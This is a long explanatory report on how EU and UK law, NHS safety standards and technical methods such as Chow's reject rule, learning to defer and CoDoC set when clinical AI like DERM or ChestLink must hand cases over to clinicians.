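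All five are capacities to intervene, and a provider could offer every one of them without defining a deferral point. Article 14 does not list any findings, scores or patient groups that clinical software must hand over to a clinician. It contains one mandatory check, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and it has no equivalent for a cancer diagnosis. Under that check, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

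Article 14 is less clear on whether some cases can go without review by a clinician. The power to override the output "in any particular situation" could mean that a person must see each result in time to change it, and ChestLink's reports of normal X-rays would not meet that requirement. But the article also requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if it forbade autonomous results. It therefore seems more likely that Article 14 allows unreviewed cases. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which may settle the question.

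### The hospital's duty to appoint overseers

Article 26, as published by the European Commission, covers the deployer and requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is easy to neglect. A junior radiologist who notices that ChestLink has cleared a suspicious image must be able to withdraw the report, or to reach someone who can do so the same day. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check, but the article sets no reading time, staffing ratio or maximum caseload.

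The deployer also remains free to organise its own resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. If Oxipit's instructions called for a monthly re-reading of normal reports, the hospital would choose who did it and when. One hospital could give the job to a consultant with a free morning, another could add it to the end of a night shift, and both would comply.

Hospitals must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Suspension is in effect a deferral point for the whole service, because every case then returns to clinicians.

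Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when AI makes or helps to make decisions about them, but only for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III. The requirement does not cover software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, so it would not oblige a hospital to tell a patient that ChestLink had written the report.

### Two dates, and where triage falls

Neither article binds hospitals yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates:

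- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Annex III covers emergency patient triage, but only some triage software belongs to the December 2027 group. The European Commission's draft guidelines include software that ranks patients in an emergency department without performing any clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service is also in this group. Triage software that is a medical device and needs a notified body follows the device route and has the later date. If the manufacturer can certify the device itself, the software comes under Annex III instead. Software that only schedules appointments is outside the triage category.

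Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes instead that both routes apply at once to triage tools that are devices. The draft partly supports each view. It describes such tools as "also" high-risk under the device route, but a few paragraphs later it treats the two routes as alternatives. Under the Omnibus, a system covered by both follows the assessment procedure in device law, but that alone does not determine the date. A hospital buying triage software of this kind would be prudent to plan for December 2027.

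Adding a clinician does not take a system out of Annex III. The Commission gives the example of software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue, which stays high-risk even though a human call-taker decides what to prioritise. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but requiring human involvement is not enough to qualify. US law, by contrast, has an exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can review.

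Cuatrecasas explains that if a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without the new duties until the design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on how its country organises health care. If a hospital does not count as one, an unchanged version of ChestLink used there could remain outside Article 26 indefinitely.

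In the meantime, the MDR applies in full, together with data protection law and national rules on medical practice. Article 4 of the AI Act already requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus clarified that nobody has to reach a specific level. A hospital that wants the five capacities before 2028 can write them into its purchase contract.

### When following a score counts as an automated decision

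The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, comes closer to regulating the individual handoff. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A letter that ends a cancer investigation would probably have such an effect.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every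 time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

The judgment concerned credit, so applying it to a hospital is an inference. By the same reasoning, a dermatologist who confirmed every benign label without opening the images would not turn DERM's output into a human decision. A colleague who examined each image and nearly always agreed would be in a different position, even if both had the same override rate. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful rather than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

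Erosion can therefore change a service's legal position. Once a decision counts as solely automated, the hospital needs one of three grounds for it: necessity for a contract, a law that authorises it, or the patient's explicit consent. If the decision is based on health data, the hospital also needs suitable safeguards, and either the patient must give explicit consent or the processing must be necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. Hospitals usually process medical records on the ground that they are providing care, which satisfies neither of these two conditions. ChestLink's unreviewed reports raise this problem from the first day of use if a normal report affects the patient significantly enough for the rules to apply.

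Article 22 also contains a deferral point. Where an automated decision rests on consent or a contract, the patient can demand that a person intervene and can contest the result. This handoff happens only if the patient asks for it, which requires knowing that software made the decision.

### The dispute over double regulation

Manufacturers object to having to satisfy both the MDR and the AI Act for the same product. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of pathology software that looks for cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check".

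The industry wanted legislators to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the EU writes corresponding requirements into the law for that sector. The European Parliament supported the move during the Omnibus negotiations, but the final compromise moved only machinery and left medical devices in Section A, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

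Opponents feared the change would weaken protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not make up for that loss.

The industry has a good argument on clinical evidence and risk management, where the two laws overlap heavily, but a weaker one on oversight, because the MDR has no equivalent of Article 14's clause on automation bias or of the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers. The burden of a second procedure is limited because AI devices go through the assessment in device law, and Lölfing advises companies to document human oversight in their device files instead of treating the AI Act as a separate exercise. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements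 where device law gives equivalent protection.

The debate has now moved to the revision of device law, where the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the MDR the main framework for AI devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would update the MDR's safety requirements to take account of the AI Act. The June progress report in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that several governments supported a single framework, while some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament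 was aiming to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a text with the governments, so the date of 2 August 2028 stands for now.

For hospitals, the main uncertainty is whether Article 26 would still apply. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union expects the laws for Section B products to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. These include Article 14, on oversight by design, but not Article 26, and the MDR places most of its duties on manufacturers. If the revision follows the same pattern, manufacturers would still have to make it possible to override ChestLink, but hospitals might have no duty under the AI Act to appoint someone able to do so.

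## What the NHS and UK regulators require

In England, a mandatory NHS standard, DCB0160, requires any organisation that brings in health software to have a clinician oversee the risk assessment and to record how it controls the risks. EU law may drop a similar duty on hospitals. As in the EU and the United States, no regulator sets a general threshold at which clinical AI must hand a patient over to a clinician. The deferral point results from several documents owned by different bodies.

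### Who is responsible for what

The MHRA decides whether software is a medical device and enforces the law on manufacturers. It works under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives older than the MDR. Its guidance asks manufacturers to define the intended use precisely, including the setting where people will use the software. The MHRA does not control how many dermatologists a hospital employs to check the results.

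NHS England sets the clinical safety standards and the purchasing rules. NHS buyers give suppliers its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a questionnaire covering clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. A product that is lawful to sell can still fail these criteria.

NICE can attach conditions when it recommends a technology, but its early assessments, such as the one for DERM, do not oblige hospitals to buy the product or follow those conditions.

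Professional regulators hold individual clinicians to account. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, treats them as responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI. It can stop a doctor from practising, but it cannot change an AI system's threshold or lengthen a clinic. In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Caroline Corby, chair of the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees these regulators, responded to new proposals on healthcare AI by saying that "professionals need clarity about what is expected of them".

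This arrangement works least well for unreviewed cases. If DERM discharges a patient with melanoma and no dermatologist saw the picture, there is no doctor's decision about that patient for the General Medical Council to examine. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the software cannot be liable. Responsibility would presumably fall on the hospital, the manufacturer or both, depending on what each had undertaken to do.

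### From the intended use to the hazard log

Two standards turn the limits of the intended use into working rules, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses the product. The 2018 versions are 4.2 and 3.2 respectively. NHS England has been reviewing both, so a hospital should check for a replacement before it starts a new assessment.

Both standards require the same steps. The organisation appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. The team lists the hazards, or ways the software could contribute to harm, and rates each by severity and likelihood. It then chooses controls to reduce the risks it cannot accept and rates the remaining risk. A hazard log records the hazards, ratings and controls, and the clinical safety case report sets out the argument that the product is safe enough to use.

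In DERM's case, an obvious hazard is that the software labels a cancer as benign. Skin Analytics can reduce that risk through the threshold and the image checks. It cannot check whether the lesion is on the sole of the patient's foot, so it has to pass that control to the hospital. The hospital decides which member of staff will check, and may add its own controls, such as a second read. The deferral point in practice depends on both organisations' decisions, so the manufacturer's instructions describe only part of it.

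The standards cover health IT systems whether or not the MHRA regulates them as medical devices. For software outside device law, they may be the only documents that require anyone to write down the clinician's role.

### When the control is a person

Both standards treat a control that depends on a human the same way as an alarm or an automatic block. The organisation must put the control in place and verify that it works. The accompanying guidance ranks design changes above training and procedures, much as the MDR does.

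A trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year might have 7,500 patients who are eligible for DERM. If 6% of those patients have cancer, the software would miss about 22 of the 450 cancers at 95% sensitivity. NICE's assessors estimated that DERM with a second read has 98% sensitivity, which would reduce the number missed to about 9. The trust could fairly record the second read as a control that prevents about 13 missed cancers a year.

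To find those 13, the readers would have to look at roughly 3,000 benign results. If they began confirming the label without studying the image, missed cancers would drift back towards 22 while the hazard log still listed the lower risk. Nobody would notice quickly, because the difference is about one patient a month and some of those cancers would take months to be found.

Verification is therefore the difficult part, and the standards do not specify a method. They set no minimum reading time or number of test cases. A hospital could file a training certificate, but to show that the reader catches errors, it would need results from cases in which the software was known to be wrong.

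DCB0160 also requires the hospital to repeat the assessment when the system changes. A new version of DERM or a decision to drop the second read would count as a change. The rule is harder to apply to erosion, because no one announces it.

### Voice tools and the legal weight of a review

Ambient voice technology listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The MHRA published guidance in 2026 on when such a tool is a medical device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that products are outside device regulation if their makers intend them solely for transcription, summarising conversations, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes "for a clinician to review". Clinical codes are the standard labels for diagnoses and treatments in NHS records.

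NHS England had been stricter in April 2025, advising that a tool using generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably be a medical device. The MHRA's position demands less of suppliers but relies more on the clinician, because no regulator examines how often these products' summaries are wrong.

An AI product's legal status depends on what the manufacturer intends the clinician to do, so it stays the same whether or not the clinician checks the output. Suppose a GP tells a patient to stop taking a blood pressure tablet, but the AI-drafted letter tells the patient to continue. A GP who reads the draft can correct the mistake in a few seconds. If the GP signs it unread, the error reaches the patient and the pharmacist under the GP's name.

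The MHRA's approach has some merit because the GP was in the room and can compare the draft with what was said. A second reader checking a label on a mole can't make that kind of comparison. But the advantage fades with time, and a GP who leaves twenty drafts until the end of the afternoon is checking the first against a memory several hours old. Missing sentences are also harder to spot than wrong ones.

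This part of the guidance applies to tools that "solely" perform the listed functions, so a supplier can't rely on it if its tool also suggests a diagnosis. A supplier would struggle to argue that its product only drafts text for a clinician if it offered a setting that sent notes to the record without review. If a hospital built that shortcut itself, the supplier's intention might be unchanged, but the hospital would have removed the review on which the product's status depends.

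The MHRA recommends that users of unregulated voice tools "carefully consider what information and practices are needed to ensure safe deployment". In practice this means following DCB0160, under which the hospital would have to list an unread draft as a hazard and say what prevents it. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an investigation into the use of these tools in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

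### Which lesions DERM may discharge

A lesion has to meet several conditions, set by more than one body, before DERM can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist.

| Condition for discharge | Who sets it | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is an adult, and the lesion is not under a nail, on a palm or sole, or already biopsied | Skin Analytics | Clinic staff, or the patient's own answers |
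| The images are of the right type and quality | Skin Analytics | The software |
| The software labels the lesion benign | Skin Analytics by default; the hospital must agree to any change | The software |
| The patient does not have black or brown skin | NICE and NHS England, as advice | The hospital, which can have these patients routed to a clinician automatically |
| A second reader agrees, where the hospital has kept that step | The hospital | A clinician |

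The software can enforce the quality check and the label every time. The measures in the other rows depend on people, or on a setting that someone has to switch on, so they could weaken without any change in the product.

NICE's support for DERM is also temporary. In 2025 it recommended the software for NHS use for three years while hospitals and the company gather more evidence. This includes evidence on how accurate DERM is in black and brown skin, and on how its autonomous use compares with dermatologists assessing photographs remotely. A hospital that uses DERM without collecting these data is outside the terms of the recommendation, even if every discharge is correct.

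Once a hospital stops the second read of benign results, it loses its routine source of information about the software's false negatives. It then has to find missed cancers another way, for example by checking whether discharged patients were later diagnosed with cancer. That takes longer and needs access to records from other hospitals and GPs.

### Meaningful human involvement

The same review also matters under data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

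Under the Act, organisations judging what is "meaningful" must consider how far the decision is reached by profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, including health. The Act does not define the term by a reading time or a rate of disagreement, but ministers can make regulations that say what does or does not qualify. The UK's data protection regulator has long given much the same advice on token reviewers as the European authorities. The EU court's SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

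For most personal data, the Act made automated decisions easier. Organisations can now take them without first finding one of the three grounds in the EU rule, as long as they provide safeguards. Health data are an exception. A significant decision that relies on them can be fully automated only in two situations:

- the patient has given explicit consent to the use of the data, or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

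A photograph of a suspicious mole is health data, and discharging a patient from the cancer pathway is probably a significant decision. The restriction on automated decisions does not apply if a dermatologist studies each benign result and can keep the patient on the pathway. If the hospital drops this second read, it must either get the patient's consent or identify a law that authorises the decision. As in the EU, its ordinary ground of providing care is not enough. Relying on consent creates another deferral point, because patients who refuse have to be seen by some other route, and the clinic needs appointments for them.

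The safeguards also apply, so the hospital must tell patients about the decision, let them put their case, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. A discharge letter could meet much of this by stating plainly that software made the assessment and giving a phone number for someone who can reopen the case.

If a hospital's second reader stops studying the images, the hospital's legal position can also change. It may be making solely automated decisions without having asked patients for consent or explained in its letters how to contest the result. It can protect itself only with evidence of what its readers do.

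### Triage in the NHS App

Patients in England use the NHS App to book appointments, order prescriptions and see their records. In its 10-Year Health Plan, published in July 2025, the government promised to add a tool called My NHS GP, which would use AI to advise people with non-urgent problems and direct them to a suitable service. The plan describes the tool only in outline and does not specify when it would defer to a clinician.

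A triage tool of this kind has more possible outcomes than DERM. It might advise a patient to call an ambulance, see a GP today, book a routine appointment, visit a pharmacist or manage the problem at home. Only the last involves no contact with a professional, so it is the equivalent of DERM's discharge. A specification should concentrate on when the tool may give that advice.

The conditions are less favourable than in dermatology. A GP has already examined most patients whose moles reach DERM, whereas nobody has seen the person typing into the app. The app has to rely on the patient's own account, and someone having a heart attack may describe it as indigestion. But the app has information about the user, so it can apply some category rules that a photograph cannot support, such as sending every parent of a baby under three months to a clinician.

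A handoff must also go to a service that is open. If a patient is assessed at 11 pm as needing a GP within four hours, the rule has to name the out-of-hours service, because the surgery is closed. Small changes in how cautious the tool is would have large effects on the health service as a whole. If a million people used the tool in a month (an invented figure), sending 1% of them to a GP instead of advising self-care would create 10,000 more appointments.

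Software that assesses symptoms and recommends what to do is likely to be a medical device, while software that only books the appointment is not. Under current UK rules, a manufacturer may be able to place a triage tool in Class I and declare it compliant without an outside assessment. Responsibility under the safety standards is less clear than in a hospital. If NHS England built the tool, it would be the manufacturer under a standard it owns. The surgeries receiving the patients would have some duties under DCB0160, but they could not choose the threshold or see the patients the tool advised to stay at home.

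Whether the automated-decision rule applies would depend on what the tool controls. A patient who is told to rest can still ring the surgery, so the advice alone may not be a significant decision. An app's refusal to offer an appointment would be much more likely to count as one.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on such problems. It took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's research disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

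The best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and its manufacturer would get fuller authorisation after the model had performed safely in practice. Hospitals that could show they were ready for AI would use it first, applying extra risk controls while they gathered evidence.

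This could turn NHS England's advice to consider a second read when starting DERM into a legal requirement. The regulator could require clinicians to review every case at first and permit unreviewed cases only at a later stage. The evidence for moving to that stage would depend on how the reviewers worked. If they tended to accept the software's label, their agreement would make it look more accurate than it was, and the regulator could permit unreviewed use on the basis of weak checks. The test would be fairer if reviewers recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

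The Commission also wants a shared-responsibility model that gives manufacturers, healthcare organisations, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts should state which risk controls the manufacturer and the buyer will each carry out, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract for DERM could, for instance, commit the company to reporting changes in the share of lesions labelled benign, and the hospital to providing a set number of hours for second reads. That would partly answer the complaint that doctors have become a liability sink. The Commission also recommends a toolbox to help organisations judge whether they are ready, and a shared collection of the controls that others use.

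Its recommendation on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, is narrower. HSSIB describes it as guidance from the MHRA to manufacturers on how to develop, design and test their products. Testing could show whether a tired reader notices a wrong label on a particular screen, but it could not control how many cases a hospital later gives that reader. The contracts and the hospital's own safety case therefore matter as much.

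The Commission wants products monitored throughout their life rather than relying on a single approval, with more regular performance reports and a way for manufacturers to report declining accuracy. It proposes fines for manufacturers that break the law, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and a public search tool for safety information about individual devices. It also found that regulators know little about the risks of the many AI products that manufacturers themselves declare to be Class I, and suggested that some need more oversight before use. A triage tool in the NHS App might be among them.

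It is uncertain whether hospitals can do their part of the monitoring. The minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting list the main topics, which include providers' ability to monitor products in use and clinicians' liability. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, called the NHS's capacity and skills "the real test". Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree sells such monitoring, reported that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use.

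At one meeting, the commissioners discussed AI agents that plan and act with little supervision, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning, which relays a Health Service Journal report on the minutes. A discussion paper proposed tiers of regulation based on how autonomous an agent is. The commissioners welcomed the idea but wanted more work on other factors that should determine the tier. They also advised that agents should progress as professionals do and "demonstrate capability over time before being exposed to higher risk activities". The FDA's discussion paper takes a similar approach with its two axes. Neither the MHRA's summary of the final recommendations nor HTN's longer account mentions tiers of autonomy, so a buyer should not expect a ready-made scale.

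Public support for AI was conditional on human oversight, but that condition is hard to apply. In Health Foundation workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, 78 people put accuracy first and considered human oversight critical to the use of AI. In the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs describe the public's challenge as finding a path for "AI to do what AI is good at" and for people to do likewise. People could still disagree about what this means for DERM. A dermatologist who audits a sample of discharges is overseeing the software, but a patient who asked for human oversight may have meant that a person would look at their mole.

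### What the government has agreed to do

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out first priorities and initial next steps for each. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the main dates:

- by December 2026, draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices
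- by spring 2027, a full plan with deadlines and responsibilities for every recommendation
- during 2027, a consultation on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.

On staged authorisation, acceptance means only a commitment to explore new pathways. The guidance on changes may matter sooner, because an update that makes DERM label more lesions as benign also moves the point at which it defers to clinicians. Hospitals need to know about such an update before it reaches their patients.

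The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme where companies test regulatory problems on real products under the agency's supervision. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), this phase will focus on monitoring after sale and managing devices safely throughout their life. The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells professionals that the reforms could bring better evidence about AI tools and clearer responsibilities. For now, a hospital that wants clear responsibilities has to write them into its contract and safety case.

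## Choosing which cases the AI must hand over

Regulators mostly let manufacturers and hospitals choose which cases the AI must hand over. Methods range from a written list of exclusions to software that predicts when a clinician will do better than the AI. The more complex methods can send clinicians fewer cases without missing more diagnoses, but they need more data, and most depend on a score that may be misleading.

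### Fixed exclusions

The simplest rule is a list of exclusions like DERM's. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) in the NHS. The software did not process images below a minimum size, examinations with missing or extra views, or mammograms of women with breast implants. In the planned workflow, these cases stay with two human readers.

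A rule like this needs a reliable way to recognise the excluded cases, but no probabilities. However, it covers only the problems someone foresaw. In the same study, the software would have recalled for further tests 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. The exclusion list did not mention the machine. A cautious specification could exclude any equipment or patient group that is scarce in the software manufacturer's test data until the hospital has run its own check.

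### Score thresholds and what a score means

Most imaging software gives each case a score, and the manufacturer or hospital sets a threshold above which a clinician must review the case. To choose the threshold, they take past cases with known outcomes and count how many diseased patients would score below each possible value. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

Kelly and colleagues set a threshold for two London breast screening services using data from around 2016, then ran the software alongside normal care from late 2023 without letting it affect any patient. At that threshold, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked cancers above healthy breasts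 about as well as it had on the old data, but a given score now corresponded to a different level of risk.

That error produced too many recalls, which staff would notice within days. A shift in the other direction could have gone unnoticed for longer, because it would have caused missed cancers while shortening the queue.

Updates can also change scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of one mammography product on Norwegian data. The older release gave its top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. If a service gave extra attention only to scores of 10, the update would change how it handled about one in sixteen of these cancers, even though the written rule stayed the same.

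A score is calibrated if it matches how often the disease occurs. Of 1,000 X-rays with a score of 2%, about 20 should show disease. Software can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if every probability it reports is half the true one. A threshold based on counting past cases can still work with badly calibrated scores, but a rule that weighs probabilities against the consequences of each decision requires calibrated ones.

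### Chow's reject rule

The best-known rule of this kind comes from C. K. Chow, whose work on classifiers that decline to answer dates from 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining. If the most likely answer has probability *q*, giving it incurs an average penalty of 1 − *q*. The classifier should therefore decline when 1 − *q* is greater than *c*, that is, when *q* is below 1 − *c*. If the penalty for declining is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the classifier hands over every case in which its most likely answer is less than 95% probable.

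*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* describes a similar arrangement for pneumonia. The software diagnosed just over half of the test X-rays with high confidence and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than the software or the radiologists alone.

Chow's rule sets the threshold from stated penalties for errors and handovers, which is better than picking a number that looks safe. But it doesn't catch confident wrong answers. If the software gives a 99% probability that an X-ray is normal because it wasn't trained to recognise a certain tumour, the case isn't handed over. Similarly, software trained on adults can return a high probability for a child's X-ray, because it can only divide probability among the answers it has.

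The rule also applies the same penalty to every handoff, regardless of who receives the case. The penalty does not depend on whether the radiologist would find a tumour the AI missed or would miss it too.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the software learns from both clinicians' past decisions and patients' outcomes to estimate whether it or the clinician is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provided a training method with a mathematical guarantee.

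The system has two parts. A classifier *h* proposes a diagnosis, and a rejector *r* decides who answers, with *r* = 1 meaning that the clinician does. For a case *x* with true diagnosis *y* and clinician's answer *e*, training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · [*e* ≠ *y*]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the formula counts only the errors of whoever answers. The best possible rejector hands over a case when the clinician's chance of being right is at least as high as the software's. If the software is 90% sure about an X-ray but radiologists get only 80% of similar X-rays right, Chow's rule with a 95% cut-off would hand the case over, while learning to defer would leave it with the software.

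Errors scored as either 0 or 1 are hard to train on directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced them with a smooth function that has the same best solution. In effect, "hand over" becomes one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and training rewards it only on cases the clinician got right.

The method needs the clinician's own decision and the true outcome for the same cases, but a service stops collecting clinicians' decisions on the cases it lets the AI decide alone. The basic version also counts all errors equally, so a hospital that considers a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary recall has to weight the errors accordingly.

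It also assumes that clinicians will perform after a handoff as they did in the training data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. When the AI was wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw its prediction. Replacing the prediction with a message that the model was deferring to them recovered some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw this message left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did, perhaps because some took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital should measure clinicians' accuracy on cases that arrive with the handoff message, because their ordinary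 accuracy may be a poor guide.

Clinicians' accuracy also changes during the day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most methods assume it stays constant. Their method tracks how often the expert has been right recently and adjusts the handoffs to match. It beat the standard method in simulations, one of which used chest X-rays and an artificial radiologist whose accuracy drifted over a working week. A real hospital would struggle to supply that record, since it may not learn for months whether a radiologist was right about a faint shadow. Another drawback is that as the radiologist tires, the software decides more cases alone, including some where it misses something a rested radiologist would have caught.

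### CoDoC and what followed

Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial product. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that needs only the finished product's score. CoDoC estimates the range of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the product, using the score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each of a separate set of past cases. Because few of these cases have the disease, it smooths the estimates so that a handful of patients do not determine the range. New cases that score within the range go to a clinician.

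The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual two readers, it reduced false positives by 25% while finding as many cancers, and cut clinicians' reading by 66%. They also tried it with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Bangladesh, and it improved on three of them.

The deferral system failed to improve much on the two most accurate products, even when the researchers let it train on the test answers and use up to ten separate ranges of scores. Those products' scores contained almost no information about where radiologists would do better. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

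All of these results came from combining archived AI scores with clinicians' archived decisions. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the settings as "hypothetical". Jabbour's experiment gives reason to doubt that clinicians who receive handoffs would perform exactly as they did in the archive.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied a similar idea to liver scarring and cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92% on its test sets. Some of CoDoC's developers also worked on the NHS mammography study in which the old threshold failed in live use. CoDoC's ranges would be exposed to the same kind of shift, although in one test the system adapted to a new American population after being tuned on only 40 local cases.

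### Pricing a missed finding

A hospital can apply the main idea of learning to defer with a much simpler formula if it uses one average miss rate for its clinicians. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, and an AI estimates the probability *p* that each one shows a finding that needs action. The AI can report the X-ray as normal or hand it over to a clinician. A missed finding costs *M*, a clinician's reading costs *R*, and clinicians miss a share *m* of the findings they are shown.

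If the AI reports the X-ray as normal, the expected cost is *pM*. If a clinician reads it, the hospital pays *R* and still faces a smaller risk of a miss, for a total of *R* + *pmM*. Ignoring false alarms, handing over is cheaper when

*p* > *R* / (*M*(1 − *m*))

With *M* = 1,000, *R* = 5 and *m* = 0.1, the threshold is 5/900, or 0.56%. The hospital pays for a reading whenever at least one in 180 such X-rays would show a finding. Only the ratio of *M* to *R* matters, so the units are arbitrary, but someone has to decide that a miss is 200 times as bad as the cost of a reading. Different findings may also need different values, since missing a collapsed lung does more immediate harm than missing a small nodule.

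Now suppose the department is overloaded. Each reading displaces other urgent work, so *R* rises to 10, and hurried clinicians miss more, so *m* rises to 0.3. (Experiments would need to measure how much workload raises the miss rate.) The threshold becomes 10/700, or 1.43%, so the formula itself sends fewer cases to clinicians when they are busy.

The effect on patients depends on how the probabilities are spread. Suppose the month's X-rays fall into four groups.

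| Probability of a finding | X-rays | Expected findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 80 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 |

At the normal threshold, clinicians read everything except the first group. At the overload threshold they also stop reading the second.

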